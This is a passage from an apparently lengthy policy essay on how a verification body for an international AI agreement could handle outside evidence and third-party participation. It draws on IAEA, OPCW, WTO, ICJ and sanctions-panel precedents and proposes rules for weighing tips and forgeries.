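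The United States and China would have stronger motives to accuse each other than members of environmental treaties do, but smaller parties might behave more like those members. Norway, for example, might well notice something odd in an American data centre on its territory, but it would have to weigh its suspicion about one building against the harm an accusation could do to its alliance with the United States.

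### Outsiders start their own monitors

People who cannot open a case can still investigate and publish what they find. In September 2026 Euronews published a report on Sudan by a team of former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), they found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but too many gaps to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons. Two of them called for an official investigation. They knew how to carry one out and had presumably done so before, but as private citizens they could not enter Sudan's military sites or make a government answer their questions.

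Governments can be shut out too. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts, which eventually had eight members, to examine breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel did much of the work of a treaty body, though it was not one. It could collect information from states, UN agencies and "other interested parties", so outside analysts could send it satellite pictures or shipping records. It wrote to governments and companies it suspected and reported their replies. Its members included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which sometimes made drafting laborious but also made its findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

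By early 2024, the UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea was looking into reports that the country was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. That March, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, arguing that the panel had lost its objectivity and was recycling biased Western information. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for renewal, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions remained in force.

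In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second that October covered North Korean cybercrime and IT workers abroad. Russia cannot veto the new team or weaken its reports, but the team has no UN mandate, and all its members were already critical of North Korea. The team may ask Moscow for an explanation, but no rule requires it to ask or to publish the answer.

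The same could happen to an AI agreement. If the United States and China both had to approve the verification body's budget or mandate, either could end an investigation that might expose its violations. The other would probably carry on with its allies, using much the same satellites, and publish reports that the accused country had no part in and saw no reason to believe.

### The Landmine Monitor

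An unofficial monitor can also work alongside a treaty for decades without this kind of dispute. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate, but it requires its parties to report each year on their stockpiles, minefields and clearance progress. Parties can ask one another for clarification and vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they have hardly used these powers. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had just won the Nobel Peace Prize for promoting the treaty, decided to check compliance itself.

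Its Landmine Monitor has appeared every year since 1999. Researchers, many of them living in the countries they cover, compare governments' official reports with news coverage, field visits, casualty records and interviews. An editorial team checks their drafts and asks for sources. The Monitor covers both parties to the treaty and countries outside it, and it invites governments to send corrections. It describes itself as neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime.

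Much of the Monitor's money comes from governments, including those of Norway, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Most of its donors are therefore among the states it monitors. This is an obvious weakness, though the states most likely to lay mines are not usually donors. Diplomats use the Monitor's figures on casualties, clearance and stockpiles at the treaty's meetings, partly because no other source covers every country in the same way.

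The campaign has also obtained at least one admission of a violation without any state opening a formal case. In 2013 journalists and Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, reported that Yemeni government forces had laid mines near the capital in 2011. In November 2013 the Yemeni prime minister's office admitted in a statement to the campaign that there had been a violation, and promised an investigation.

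Yemen had a new government by then, so it was admitting its predecessor's misconduct, which is easier than admitting its own. Landmines also suit this kind of monitoring because they stay in the ground and injure people who can describe what happened. A forbidden training run injures nobody at the time and leaves nothing behind for a researcher to photograph. An "AI Monitor" could probably keep good records of large data centres, as Epoch AI already does, but not of what the chips were computing.

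### What restriction saves and costs

Allowing only member states to raise a case could save considerable time. A challenge inspection takes only days because the OPCW does not have to decide whether the accuser has a good case, and it can skip this step because so few are entitled to accuse. If any company could send inspectors anywhere at 12 hours' notice, somebody would have to screen the requests first, which would soon use up the 12 hours. But nobody has yet tested the timetable on a real suspect. According to the OPCW, by May 2025, 51 parties had still not said at which airport or border crossing an inspection team should arrive, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the team could use.

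Restricting cases to member states should also make it easier to keep secrets. A government can show classified satellite pictures to a small verification body more safely than to one that must share its files with complainants. But this may not be enough. In the Sudan case, governments with evidence kept it to themselves even when Dallafior offered confidentiality.

The strongest argument for letting only member states raise a case is perhaps that it limits harassment. Under Article IX the accuser is a government that puts its name to the request, may have to pay if it abuses the right, and can expect the accused to look for ways to retaliate. An AI company that wanted to slow down a competitor would first have to convince its own government. This offers some protection, but less than it seems, because governments often share their companies' interests. The congressional committee that heard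 OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek already saw Chinese AI companies as a problem.

Despite these savings, the rule leaves some cases unraised. If the State Department set aside the Malaysian electricity company's meter readings to avoid a quarrel with China, the company might send them to a newspaper or a research group. China would then learn of the accusation when it was published. The publisher would not have to give China a hearing and might not have the means to check its reply.

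Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a mistaken report about a data centre could help to justify a military strike, whereas one about landmines may embarrass a government.

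## How should inspectors treat evidence they did not collect?

If the Malaysian electricity company sent its meter readings to the verification body instead of a newspaper, the body would have to decide whether to believe them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has faced such decisions since the early 1990s. Its most important outside evidence has come from intelligence services, which know more than an electricity company and usually have a motive for sharing what they know.

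### The legal basis

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities and gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. The agency takes "all" to include undeclared material, which it is unlikely to find from declarations alone. Under Article VIII of the agency's statute, member states should also share information that they think would help. Neither the agreement nor the statute mentions satellite pictures or stolen documents or rules them out.

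The agency made little use of this freedom until 1991, when the extent of Iraq's hidden programme became known. That year the agency set up a unit to analyse open sources and told its board of governors that it was using public information and member states' intelligence, according to IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement the board approved in 1997, gave inspectors access to more places.

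The agency uses "third party information" to mean anything that a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state. A nuclear counterpart of the electricity company could therefore write to the agency, but the document does not entitle it to a reply. This is the filtered participation described earlier.

Staff first ask whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter falls under safeguards. A team responsible for the country then compares the information with the country's declarations, inspection results, trade data and the satellite pictures that the agency buys from about 20 companies. If something does not fit, the agency always asks the country first, and an inspection may follow.

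Outside information makes up a tiny share of what the agency receives. Each year it gets about 700,000 accounting entries from governments, compared with some 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods. The small share somewhat understates the importance of outside information, because a few items from outsiders have started some of the agency's biggest disputes. The agency acknowledges that some third-party information has proved not to be credible, but does not say how much.

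### North Korea's hidden storey

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the country declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had extracted in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sampled the plutonium and the waste from extracting it. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that the two did not match (IAEA, 1993). The samples suggested several operations and some undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

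In September 1992 two officials visited a building that the agency suspected of holding the missing waste. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. But American satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout suited to nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth, shrubs and trees. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA staff recall that they could recognise the second site because it resembled one they knew in Iraq, and that Moscow had supplied both.

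The agency asked for an informal visit, and in February 1993 it formally demanded a special inspection, its first such demand at an undeclared site. Blix showed the pictures to the board in a closed session, and the board backed the demand without a vote. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors never got samples from the two sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

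The pictures were persuasive largely because the inspectors' own samples had already revealed a discrepancy. The inspectors therefore had their own reason to look for the waste, although Washington could suggest where to look. The waste was also bulky, at about 200 cubic metres for every kilogram of plutonium, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have a similar problem, since the chips are much bulkier than the finished model.

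### The Niger letters

Ten years later the agency examined documents that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq. The British government had emphasized Iraq's supposed interest in foreign uranium in an autumn 2002 white paper. The United States gave the documents to the agency only in February 2003, after what Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* describes as months of pleading.

The inspectors saw within a few hours that the documents were fakes. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another had an obviously false signature of Niger's president. A senior IAEA official said that someone using Google could have spotted the errors. The agency then questioned both governments, compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger and consulted outside experts. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council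 on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" in his statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo written four days after ElBaradei's statement, does not dispute the finding and says the United States expressed doubts about the documents when it gave them to the inspectors. A trial exhibit released by the US Department of Justice adds that the CIA received translations only on 7 February, after American officials had briefed the IAEA. The exhibit identifies errors of format and grammar in the originals as key clues, and a translator may well correct such errors.

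ElBaradei said that a number of states had provided the documents, but the forgeries came from a single Italian intermediary. Several intelligence services had circulated reports based on them, so the number of governments repeating the claim was not evidence that it was true.

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) cautioned that the forged letters did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. The report came after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq on 20 March, too late to affect the decision to go to war.

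### The Iranian archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took what Israel described as 55,000 pages and 183 discs about Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Israel passed material to the IAEA, and that September it publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a store for nuclear equipment. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it does not have to let inspectors search its own territory for undeclared material. But it belongs to the IAEA and, like any other member, may send the agency information.

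According to a report by the IAEA (2025), the agency put questions to Iran in 2019 and gave it detailed reasons for them, rather than declaring it guilty on the basis of the archive. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three undeclared places, Turquzabad, Varamin and one the agency calls "Marivan", and found particles of man-made uranium at all three. They did not seek access to a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had thoroughly cleared the site years before.

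In 2023 the agency dropped its questions about the particles at Marivan after Iran offered a possible explanation. Iran never satisfied the agency about those at Varamin and Turquzabad. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found Iran's explanations for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad not technically credible. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency concluded that three of the four places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined.

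### Can a hostile state steer the inspectors?

*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's reply to the report, argues that the main findings rest on forged or unverified material from a country that has sabotaged Iranian facilities and assassinated Iranian scientists. It calls the authenticity of the photographs from Marivan "highly questionable" and complains that the agency used a single poor satellite picture to link containers at Varamin with those at Turquzabad. Iran blames sabotage for the uranium particles.

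The particles are good evidence that undeclared material had been in places Israel had pointed to. Sabotage is possible, since agents who could empty one warehouse in Tehran could presumably contaminate another. But according to Iran's own note, the agency said that particles at Turquzabad matched those at an Iranian laboratory, so a saboteur would have needed the right uranium as well as access to the site. The particles are much weaker evidence of what anyone meant to do with the material, and the agency has to rely more on documents to establish that.

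Iran has a better point about procedure. It says it first heard of several matters from the report, including uranium cylinders at Varamin and a type of neutron source at Lavisan-Shian. If so, the agency broke its own rule of asking the country first. Critics had already accused the agency of inconsistency over an earlier set of Iranian documents, which came from the United States and other governments. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) contrasted the agency's scrutiny of the Niger letters with its apparent lack of concern that the Iranian papers had no security markings or seals. Missing seals do not prove forgery, but inspectors should be able to show that they ask the same questions about documents from every government.

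Russia has had similar worries for years, and its questions helped start a debate in Vienna about the IAEA's practice of assessing each country as a whole, using every source. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, some states even challenged the agency's authority to look for undeclared material. The agency responded with the 2014 document, in which it promised to validate every item of information and to act only after thorough analysis.

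This approach may satisfy more Russians than the public dispute suggests. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), Russian and American experts, speaking in a personal capacity, agreed that the agency does not take outside information at face value. They also agreed that it may use such information to plan its work but should draw conclusions from its own information. Some wanted a standard protocol for receiving outside information.

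Corroboration does not fully answer the objection, because inspectors can check only the tips they receive. Israel's intelligence service studies Iran far more closely than Israel's friends, so even accurate tips would direct inspectors towards Israel's enemies. Open sources could help correct this, though outside analysts also tend to watch countries that their own governments distrust. An AI agreement could reduce the bias by reserving part of the inspectors' time for sites chosen at random from the declarations.

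By 2026 the dispute was about access as well as sources. Iran stopped cooperating after the 2025 bombing, except for allowing occasional visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station. A new inspection agreement reached in Cairo lasted until Iran declared it over on 20 November 2025 (IAEA, 2026). Another war began on 28 February 2026, a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites (Mint, *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*). Iran has warned Western countries against making the agency a tool of war.

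On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* lists Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. In a joint statement quoted in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran, Russia and China said the referral had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Russia and China can veto any action by the council.

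In November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says the attacks have made safe access impossible. By keeping inspectors out, Iran makes the agency more dependent on satellites and foreign intelligence, the sources the agency trusts least.

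### Other people's samples in Syria

In 2013 a spokesman for the OPCW, whose chemical weapons inspectors worked in Syria, said that it would never test samples its own inspectors had not gathered, because it had to account for them from the field to the laboratory. To keep this record, known as the chain of custody, inspectors photograph each sample, seal it in a numbered container and log every handover. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample sent for testing, and the OPCW adds control samples to catch mistakes.

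The OPCW relaxed the rule during the war. It created a fact-finding mission in 2014, and within weeks attackers hit the mission's convoy with a bomb and gunfire. When sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the mission judged the site too dangerous to visit. Its members went to Turkey instead, where they attended autopsies, watched doctors take samples from victims and interviewed witnesses, some of whom they found through Syrian aid and rescue groups. They also accepted soil and other samples from people who had been at the site.

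The mission acknowledged that it could not fully verify who had handled these samples before it received them. It compared the laboratory results with the witnesses' accounts, photographs and the samples from the autopsies. The Syrian government, which denied responsibility, later supplied its own samples from the site, and these also contained sarin. Two sides in a civil war had little reason to help each other fake a result, so the matching results were stronger evidence than either set of samples alone.

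The evidence identified the chemical but not who had used it. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site and that the chain of custody was broken. It vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and later did the same with the North Korea panel.

### Douma

The next dispute arose even though inspectors visited the site. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. Inspectors reached the scene two weeks later and took their own samples. Meanwhile Russia flew a group of Syrians to The Hague to tell diplomats that no chemical attack had happened. The OPCW had asked that its own mission interview them first, which was sensible because speaking publicly can commit a witness to a story before anyone has tested it.

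In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It found no nerve agent. An internal engineering assessment then leaked. Its author thought the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. A second former inspector complained that managers had edited an early draft to overstate the evidence.

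An OPCW inquiry found that both men had breached confidentiality. It said one had never belonged to the mission and the other had left before the mission did most of its analysis. In 2023 a separate OPCW team, set up to identify those responsible, concluded on reasonable grounds that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team had reviewed 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and over 19,000 files, and had considered whether someone had staged the attack. Syria and Russia rejected the conclusion.

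The later investigation is considerably stronger than the leaked assessment, but the leaks did lasting damage, partly because the public learned of the disagreement from them and not from the OPCW. A chain of custody can show that nobody tampered with a gas cylinder, but not that the inspectors correctly interpreted the dent in it. To show that, an organisation needs to record dissent and explain why it was outvoted.

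### Forgeries made with AI

The forger of the Niger uranium documents named a minister who had been out of office for eleven years. Someone using a current language model would be much less likely to make that mistake. Fischer (2026), in *Too much information, too little IAEA*, warns that false information already makes open-source evidence on nuclear sites harder to verify. Inspectors of AI would handle invoices, server logs, emails and photographs, nearly all of which a model can imitate.

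Software cannot yet reliably catch such fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source detectors scored 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older academic tests. Commercial detectors did better but still trailed human forensic specialists. In a 2025 Microsoft study, some 12,500 ordinary people made 287,000 judgements about whether images were real, and only 62% were right. They did worst on landscapes, which is a concern for inspectors who must judge pictures of buildings in open country. Image generators have improved since both studies, so detection may now be less accurate than these results suggest.

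Microsoft reported that its own detector was right more than 95% of the time, but even that accuracy would not be enough to settle cases. Suppose a verification body received 1,000 pictures, 10 of them fake, and its detector was wrong 5% of the time on both genuine and fake pictures. The detector would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 50 genuine pictures, so roughly five out of six accusations of forgery would be false.

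Inspectors can often check what a picture shows more easily than they can check the picture itself. A data centre does not move, so inspectors who doubt a satellite image can order a new one from another company, or look in several companies' archives for the same week. A forger would have to deceive all of those companies. An invoice for chips should match the seller's ledger and a customs record. Photographs are harder to check when the scene is gone. Some cameras now attach a digital signature to each picture, but in 2025 Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken.

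Server logs are the most awkward case because an edited copy looks just like an original. The agreement could require data centres to send the body a daily "hash" of their logs, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one line of a log would change its hash, so inspectors could later tell whether the log had been altered since that day. Hashes would not help if the operator had falsified the log from the start, or if the data centre was undeclared.

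As forgeries improve, violators can also more easily claim that genuine evidence is fake. A body that relied on how convincing a photograph looked would have no good way to rebut that claim.

### Rules for AI evidence

These cases suggest five rules for an AI verification body, each of which an auditor could check afterwards from its files:

1. The body can trace each item from the person or machine that produced it to its own records, and notes any gaps.
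2. Before it finds a violation, it has support for the central claim from a separate origin. Several governments passing on the same letter count as one source.
3. It states its confidence on a published scale, and records any disagreement among its staff.
4. It keeps a list of everyone who has learned a source's identity, and no party appears on the list without the source's consent.
5. It does not send inspectors or find a violation on the word of a single source that stands to gain.

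The fifth rule would still let the body ask questions and buy satellite images, much as the IAEA begins by writing to the government. The rule would have stopped anyone from acting on the Niger letters. It would not have protected North Korea, whose own samples had exposed it, or kept the board from acting on the uranium in Iran. The draft superintelligence agreement's duty to share everything with the United States and China would break the fourth rule.

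Tracing where an item came from can conflict with protecting its source. A reasonable compromise is for a few officials to know who the source is and for the accused to receive only the substance. But the substance can still identify the source, for example if it comes from a log that only three people had access to. When the agency pressed Iran about the earlier documents, the governments that had supplied them would not let it hand over copies of many of them. This protected the sources but gave Iran an excuse not to answer.

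The rules are not very demanding for the Malaysian electricity company, which could send dated readings straight from its meters. It has no obvious interest in harming a customer that pays for 40 megawatts. A new satellite picture might take a few days and would show whether the building had cooling equipment or the smelting halls of an aluminium works. Speed is essential because a finished training run may leave only files that someone can delete, whereas the IAEA could still find uranium at Varamin some seventeen years after the work there had stopped.

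The second rule is hardest on an engineer who reports a secret project known to a dozen people, because there may be no separate evidence until inspectors get inside. If the engineer has nothing to gain, the fifth rule would allow a visit based on their report alone. But a reward for informants, like the one proposed for AI whistleblowers, would give them something to gain, so the body would need other evidence before sending inspectors. An unexplained rise in a building's electricity use might be enough.

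## Should outsiders take part in disputes, and should the accused be heard?

The Malaysian electricity company could act only as a witness and send in its meter readings. If it also asked to see the accused government's reply, pointed out mistakes in it and spoke at a hearing, it would be closer to a litigant, with its own view of how the case should end.

International courts treat submitting information very differently from taking part in a dispute. In 2000, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel judging Australia's restrictions on imported salmon received an unsolicited letter from a group called Concerned Fishermen and Processors. Beyerlin (2001) reports in *The Role of NGOs in International Environmental Litigation* that the panel found the letter relevant and accepted it into the record. This did not give the group a right to see Australia's answer or attend a hearing.

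Outsiders who want more than this can ask for one of two roles. An amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", helps the judges by offering information and arguments. An intervener joins the case to protect a legal interest of its own that the judgment may affect. Beyerlin notes that campaign groups can seldom show such an interest, so they can usually hope only to be friends of the court. The electricity company would be in much the same position, since it might lose a customer but has no legal interest in what the chips were computing. The data centre's owner, however, could lose the whole business.

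### Third parties at the WTO

At the WTO, a "third party" is another member state with an interest in the dispute. The complaining government must first hold private consultations with the one it accuses. If these fail, it can ask for a panel, usually of three people, and the rules provide for an appeal to a standing Appellate Body. (That body has heard no new appeals since December 2019, when a US block on appointments left it with too few members.)

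Any WTO member that gives notice of a "substantial interest" in a dispute may read both sides' first written arguments, submit its own and speak at a session of the panel's first hearing. The panel can grant it further rights, such as attending the later hearing. Antoniadis, in *Enhanced Third Party Rights in the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, traces these extra rights to panels' discretion and to concern for due process. A third party can make arguments in an appeal but cannot file one.

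Konken (2018) points out in *Silence is Golden?* that a country can use the third-party role to benefit from the power of others. This would suit the smaller parties to an AI agreement. For example, Norway might back an American complaint about a Chinese computing cluster without having to lead the case.

Third-party governments can also make early settlement less likely, as Busch and Reinhardt (2006) found in *Three's a Crowd*. They studied disputes begun between the WTO's founding in 1995 and the end of 2002, by which time members had filed about 275. Because judges see only the disputes that the parties fail to settle, third parties also affect which cases reach a ruling. Comparing rulings with and without third parties therefore means comparing two different sets of cases.

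Third parties probably make a deal harder to reach because each wants something from it, and because a government that makes a concession in front of others may have to offer it to them too. However, large disputes attract more third parties and may be harder to settle anyway. A study of past cases can adjust for the size of a dispute but cannot entirely rule it out as an explanation.

*Measuring the Cost of Privacy* later examined whether early settlement is desirable by comparing trade in the disputed products after settlements and after rulings, using disputes from 1995 to 2011. It found that when governments settled early and in private, the complainant gained far more than other members did. This advantage disappeared after a public ruling and was smaller when third parties took part. The deals that third parties prevent may therefore be partly at their own expense.

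A complainant in a trade dispute can often keep consultations private. The main trade treaty has two articles under which a government can request them, and other governments may ask to join only if the complainant uses Article XXII. *Who Gets to Be in the Room* examines how complainants use this choice to control participation.

An early settlement in an AI case might mean that a developer had shut down an illegal cluster, or that the United States and China had each agreed to overlook one of the other's illegal clusters. Third-party participation would make both outcomes harder to reach in private. A sensible rule might let the two governments negotiate alone but require them to tell the other parties what they had agreed.

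### The asbestos briefs

Only WTO members have third-party rights, so companies and campaign groups have tried to take part in disputes by submitting friend-of-the-court briefs. In 1998 a panel refused to consider unsolicited briefs from environmental groups in a dispute over an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles from shrimp nets. According to the WTO's index of its own case law, the Appellate Body overruled the panel. It held that a panel could accept or reject such briefs as it saw fit, and would not be swamped by them "unless that panel allows itself to be so deluged".

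In 2000, in a case about steel, the Appellate Body claimed the same discretion for itself. It also stressed that outsiders have no right to make submissions, and that it has no duty to consider any except those from the parties and third parties.

That autumn Canada appealed in its case against France's ban on asbestos. The panel had upheld the ban on health grounds, and the Appellate Body expected many briefs. On 8 November it published a procedure for this appeal only. Anyone who wanted to file a brief had to apply first, in no more than three pages, by noon on 16 November. Applicants had to explain their interest in the case and what they could add to the parties' arguments. They also had to disclose any connection, financial or otherwise, with a party or third party.

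Howse, in *Membership and Its Privileges*, defends this procedure as a sensible answer to two problems. Appeals normally lasted only 60 to 90 days, and governments needed enough of that time to reply to any brief. They also needed to know who was behind a brief, since a government might otherwise fund a supposedly independent group to make an argument it was embarrassed to make itself. An AI verification body would face the same problem with a research group funded by a developer's competitor.

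The Appellate Body received seventeen applications, six of them late, and rejected them all. The applicants included Greenpeace, the European Chemical Industry Council, Indian makers of asbestos-cement pipes and Howse, a law professor. Howse describes a form letter saying that the applicant had not sufficiently met the formal requirements. He found it insulting, but concedes that the judges may not have needed any of the briefs. They upheld the French ban in March 2001.

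By then the procedure had caused a political crisis. IBAS, a group that campaigns for a ban on asbestos, reports in *The WTO* that Egypt called for a special meeting of the General Council, which includes all members, and that Pakistan's representative demanded a resignation. Capdevila (2000), in *Civil Society Groups Spark Power Battle within WTO*, reported that every speaker except the United States criticised the Appellate Body. The council's chair promised to tell the Appellate Body to use "extreme caution".

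Many developing countries had three objections. The first was that the WTO belongs to its members, and seven judges had made a rule that only governments could make.

The second concerned fairness between members and outsiders. A member that had not notified its interest at the panel stage could not take part in the appeal, but a campaign group could now apply to do so. Third World Network, a research and campaign group based in Malaysia, complained that this gave non-members, including industry lobbies, more rights than members. The complaint was exaggerated, because outsiders had gained only a chance of having their briefs read. But members that had missed the panel stage lacked even that chance until 2002, when the Appellate Body ruled that it could accept a brief from Morocco, which had not registered as a third party in a dispute about the naming of sardines.

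The third objection, as summarised by CUTS, an Indian consumer organisation, was that civil society groups in poorer countries are much weaker than those in rich ones, so allowing outside briefs would mostly admit groups from rich countries. Howse replies that groups from developing countries had joined in one of the turtle briefs, and that rich countries' trade officials disliked civil society groups just as much but let poorer countries do the objecting. He adds that large companies hardly need briefs, since they can already talk to ministers and delegates. Howse is not a neutral observer, because his own application was rejected, but the asbestos applications partly support him. Several came from India, and one each from Argentina and South Korea, though most of the Indian ones came from industry rather than civil society.

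The Appellate Body did not repeat the experiment in the cases that Howse describes. When he submitted a brief in a later stage of the turtle dispute, it said that it did not need to consider the brief, which preserved its right to consider later ones. Howse suspects that judges read such briefs anyway and are influenced by the good ones. He finds this encouraging, but it is bad for the opposing government, which cannot answer an argument that officially played no part in the decision. A panel in a dispute about tuna labels did better. It found relevant information in a brief from Humane Society International and an American law school, and asked Mexico to comment before relying on it.

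A party can also attach an outsider's brief to its own submission, as the United States did in the turtle case. The judges then have to consider the brief, but the outsider has to find a willing government and let it choose which pages to use. The electricity company could get its readings before an AI tribunal this way if the US government were willing to submit them.

### Thirty-three states at the International Court of Justice

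Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, and its statute gives other states two ways to intervene. Under Article 62, a state may ask to intervene if it thinks the decision may affect its legal interests. The judges decide whether it has shown this, and they have often rejected such requests. Under Article 63, a state has a right to intervene when a case turns on the meaning of a treaty to which it is a party. If it uses this right, the court's interpretation binds it too.

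States rarely used Article 63 before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia justified the war partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine took Russia to the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, asking the judges to declare the accusation false and the use of force based on it unlawful. By the end of the year, 33 states, most of them European and broadly on Ukraine's side, had filed declarations of intervention.

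Russia objected that these states were really joining Ukraine as litigants, which would make the contest unequal. In June 2023 the court admitted 32 of them, holding that their motives did not matter as long as they addressed only the meaning of the convention. It excluded the United States from that stage, which concerned only the court's jurisdiction, because the United States had never fully accepted the clause of the convention that grants that jurisdiction.

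The court allowed the other 32 to address only the interpretation of the clauses relevant to jurisdiction, so they could not introduce evidence about the war. The court took written observations from them and set aside one day of the September hearings for them to speak. In February 2024 it ruled that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but that the convention did not cover the claim about Russia's use of force. Many of the 32 had argued unsuccessfully for a broader reading.

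The limits on subject matter are worth copying. If two dozen American allies joined a case against China, they might have useful views on what counts as a "training run", but their opinions on what was inside a particular building would add nothing without evidence.

Much less of this would reach outsiders if an AI agreement copied the rules:

| Rule | State outside the agreement | Company |
|---|---|---|
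| WTO third-party rights | No | No |
| WTO unsolicited briefs | If the judges agree | If the judges agree |
| ICJ Article 62 | If the decision may affect its legal interests | No |
| ICJ Article 63 | No | No |

Article 62 is therefore the only one of these provisions that gives a true non-party grounds for taking part that don't depend on goodwill. Malaysia would have a reasonable claim if the dispute concerned rights over a building on its territory, but probably not if it merely had useful customs records. Article 62 would also apply only if the agreement sent disputes to the ICJ, and the draft superintelligence agreement sends them to a council led by the United States and China.

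Companies and campaign groups have been slightly more successful elsewhere. In 2001 a tribunal was hearing a Canadian company's claim against the United States under NAFTA. Four campaign groups asked to file written arguments, read the parties' briefs, speak at the hearing and watch it. The tribunal decided it had the power to accept written arguments, but could not open the hearing or the documents to the groups without the parties' consent. It thought refusing all outside briefs could do "positive harm" to confidence in the process.

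The ICJ also protects absent states by refusing to decide a case if it would first have to rule on whether a state that has not agreed to take part broke the law. In 1953 Italy asked the court to settle a claim to gold that belonged to Albania's central bank and that German forces had taken from Rome during the Second World War. The court refused the next year because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not agreed to take part. Unless the agreement included a similar rule, an AI council could find Malaysia guilty of hiding a cluster even if Malaysia had not agreed to take part.

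### Kadi's frozen accounts

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no hearing and no chance to face his accuser, and nobody showed him the evidence. The committee consisted of the governments on the council, so to get off the list he needed a state to argue for him and every member to agree.

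Kadi and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden that transferred money to Somalia, each sued in the EU courts. In 2005 a lower court held that it had almost no power to review a decision by the Security Council. The European Court of Justice overruled it in September 2008. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, and that the EU had violated the claimants' right to be heard and to effective review by a court, as well as Kadi's right to property. The judges annulled the EU measure that applied the UN list to the claimants, which left the list itself unchanged. They kept the measure in force for three months so that the EU could correct its mistake before the claimants could move their money.

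The court accepted that the authorities need not warn people before freezing their assets, because a warning would give the owners time to move the money. But the authorities had to give their reasons with the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. This approach would suit reversible measures in AI cases. A verification body could ask parties to suspend chip deliveries to the Malaysian hosting firm at once, then give the firm its reasons and a few weeks to reply. If the firm turned out to be smelting aluminium, the body could lift the suspension. Hearing the accused afterwards would not work for the military strikes that the draft superintelligence agreement permits against non-parties, because nobody can undo a strike.

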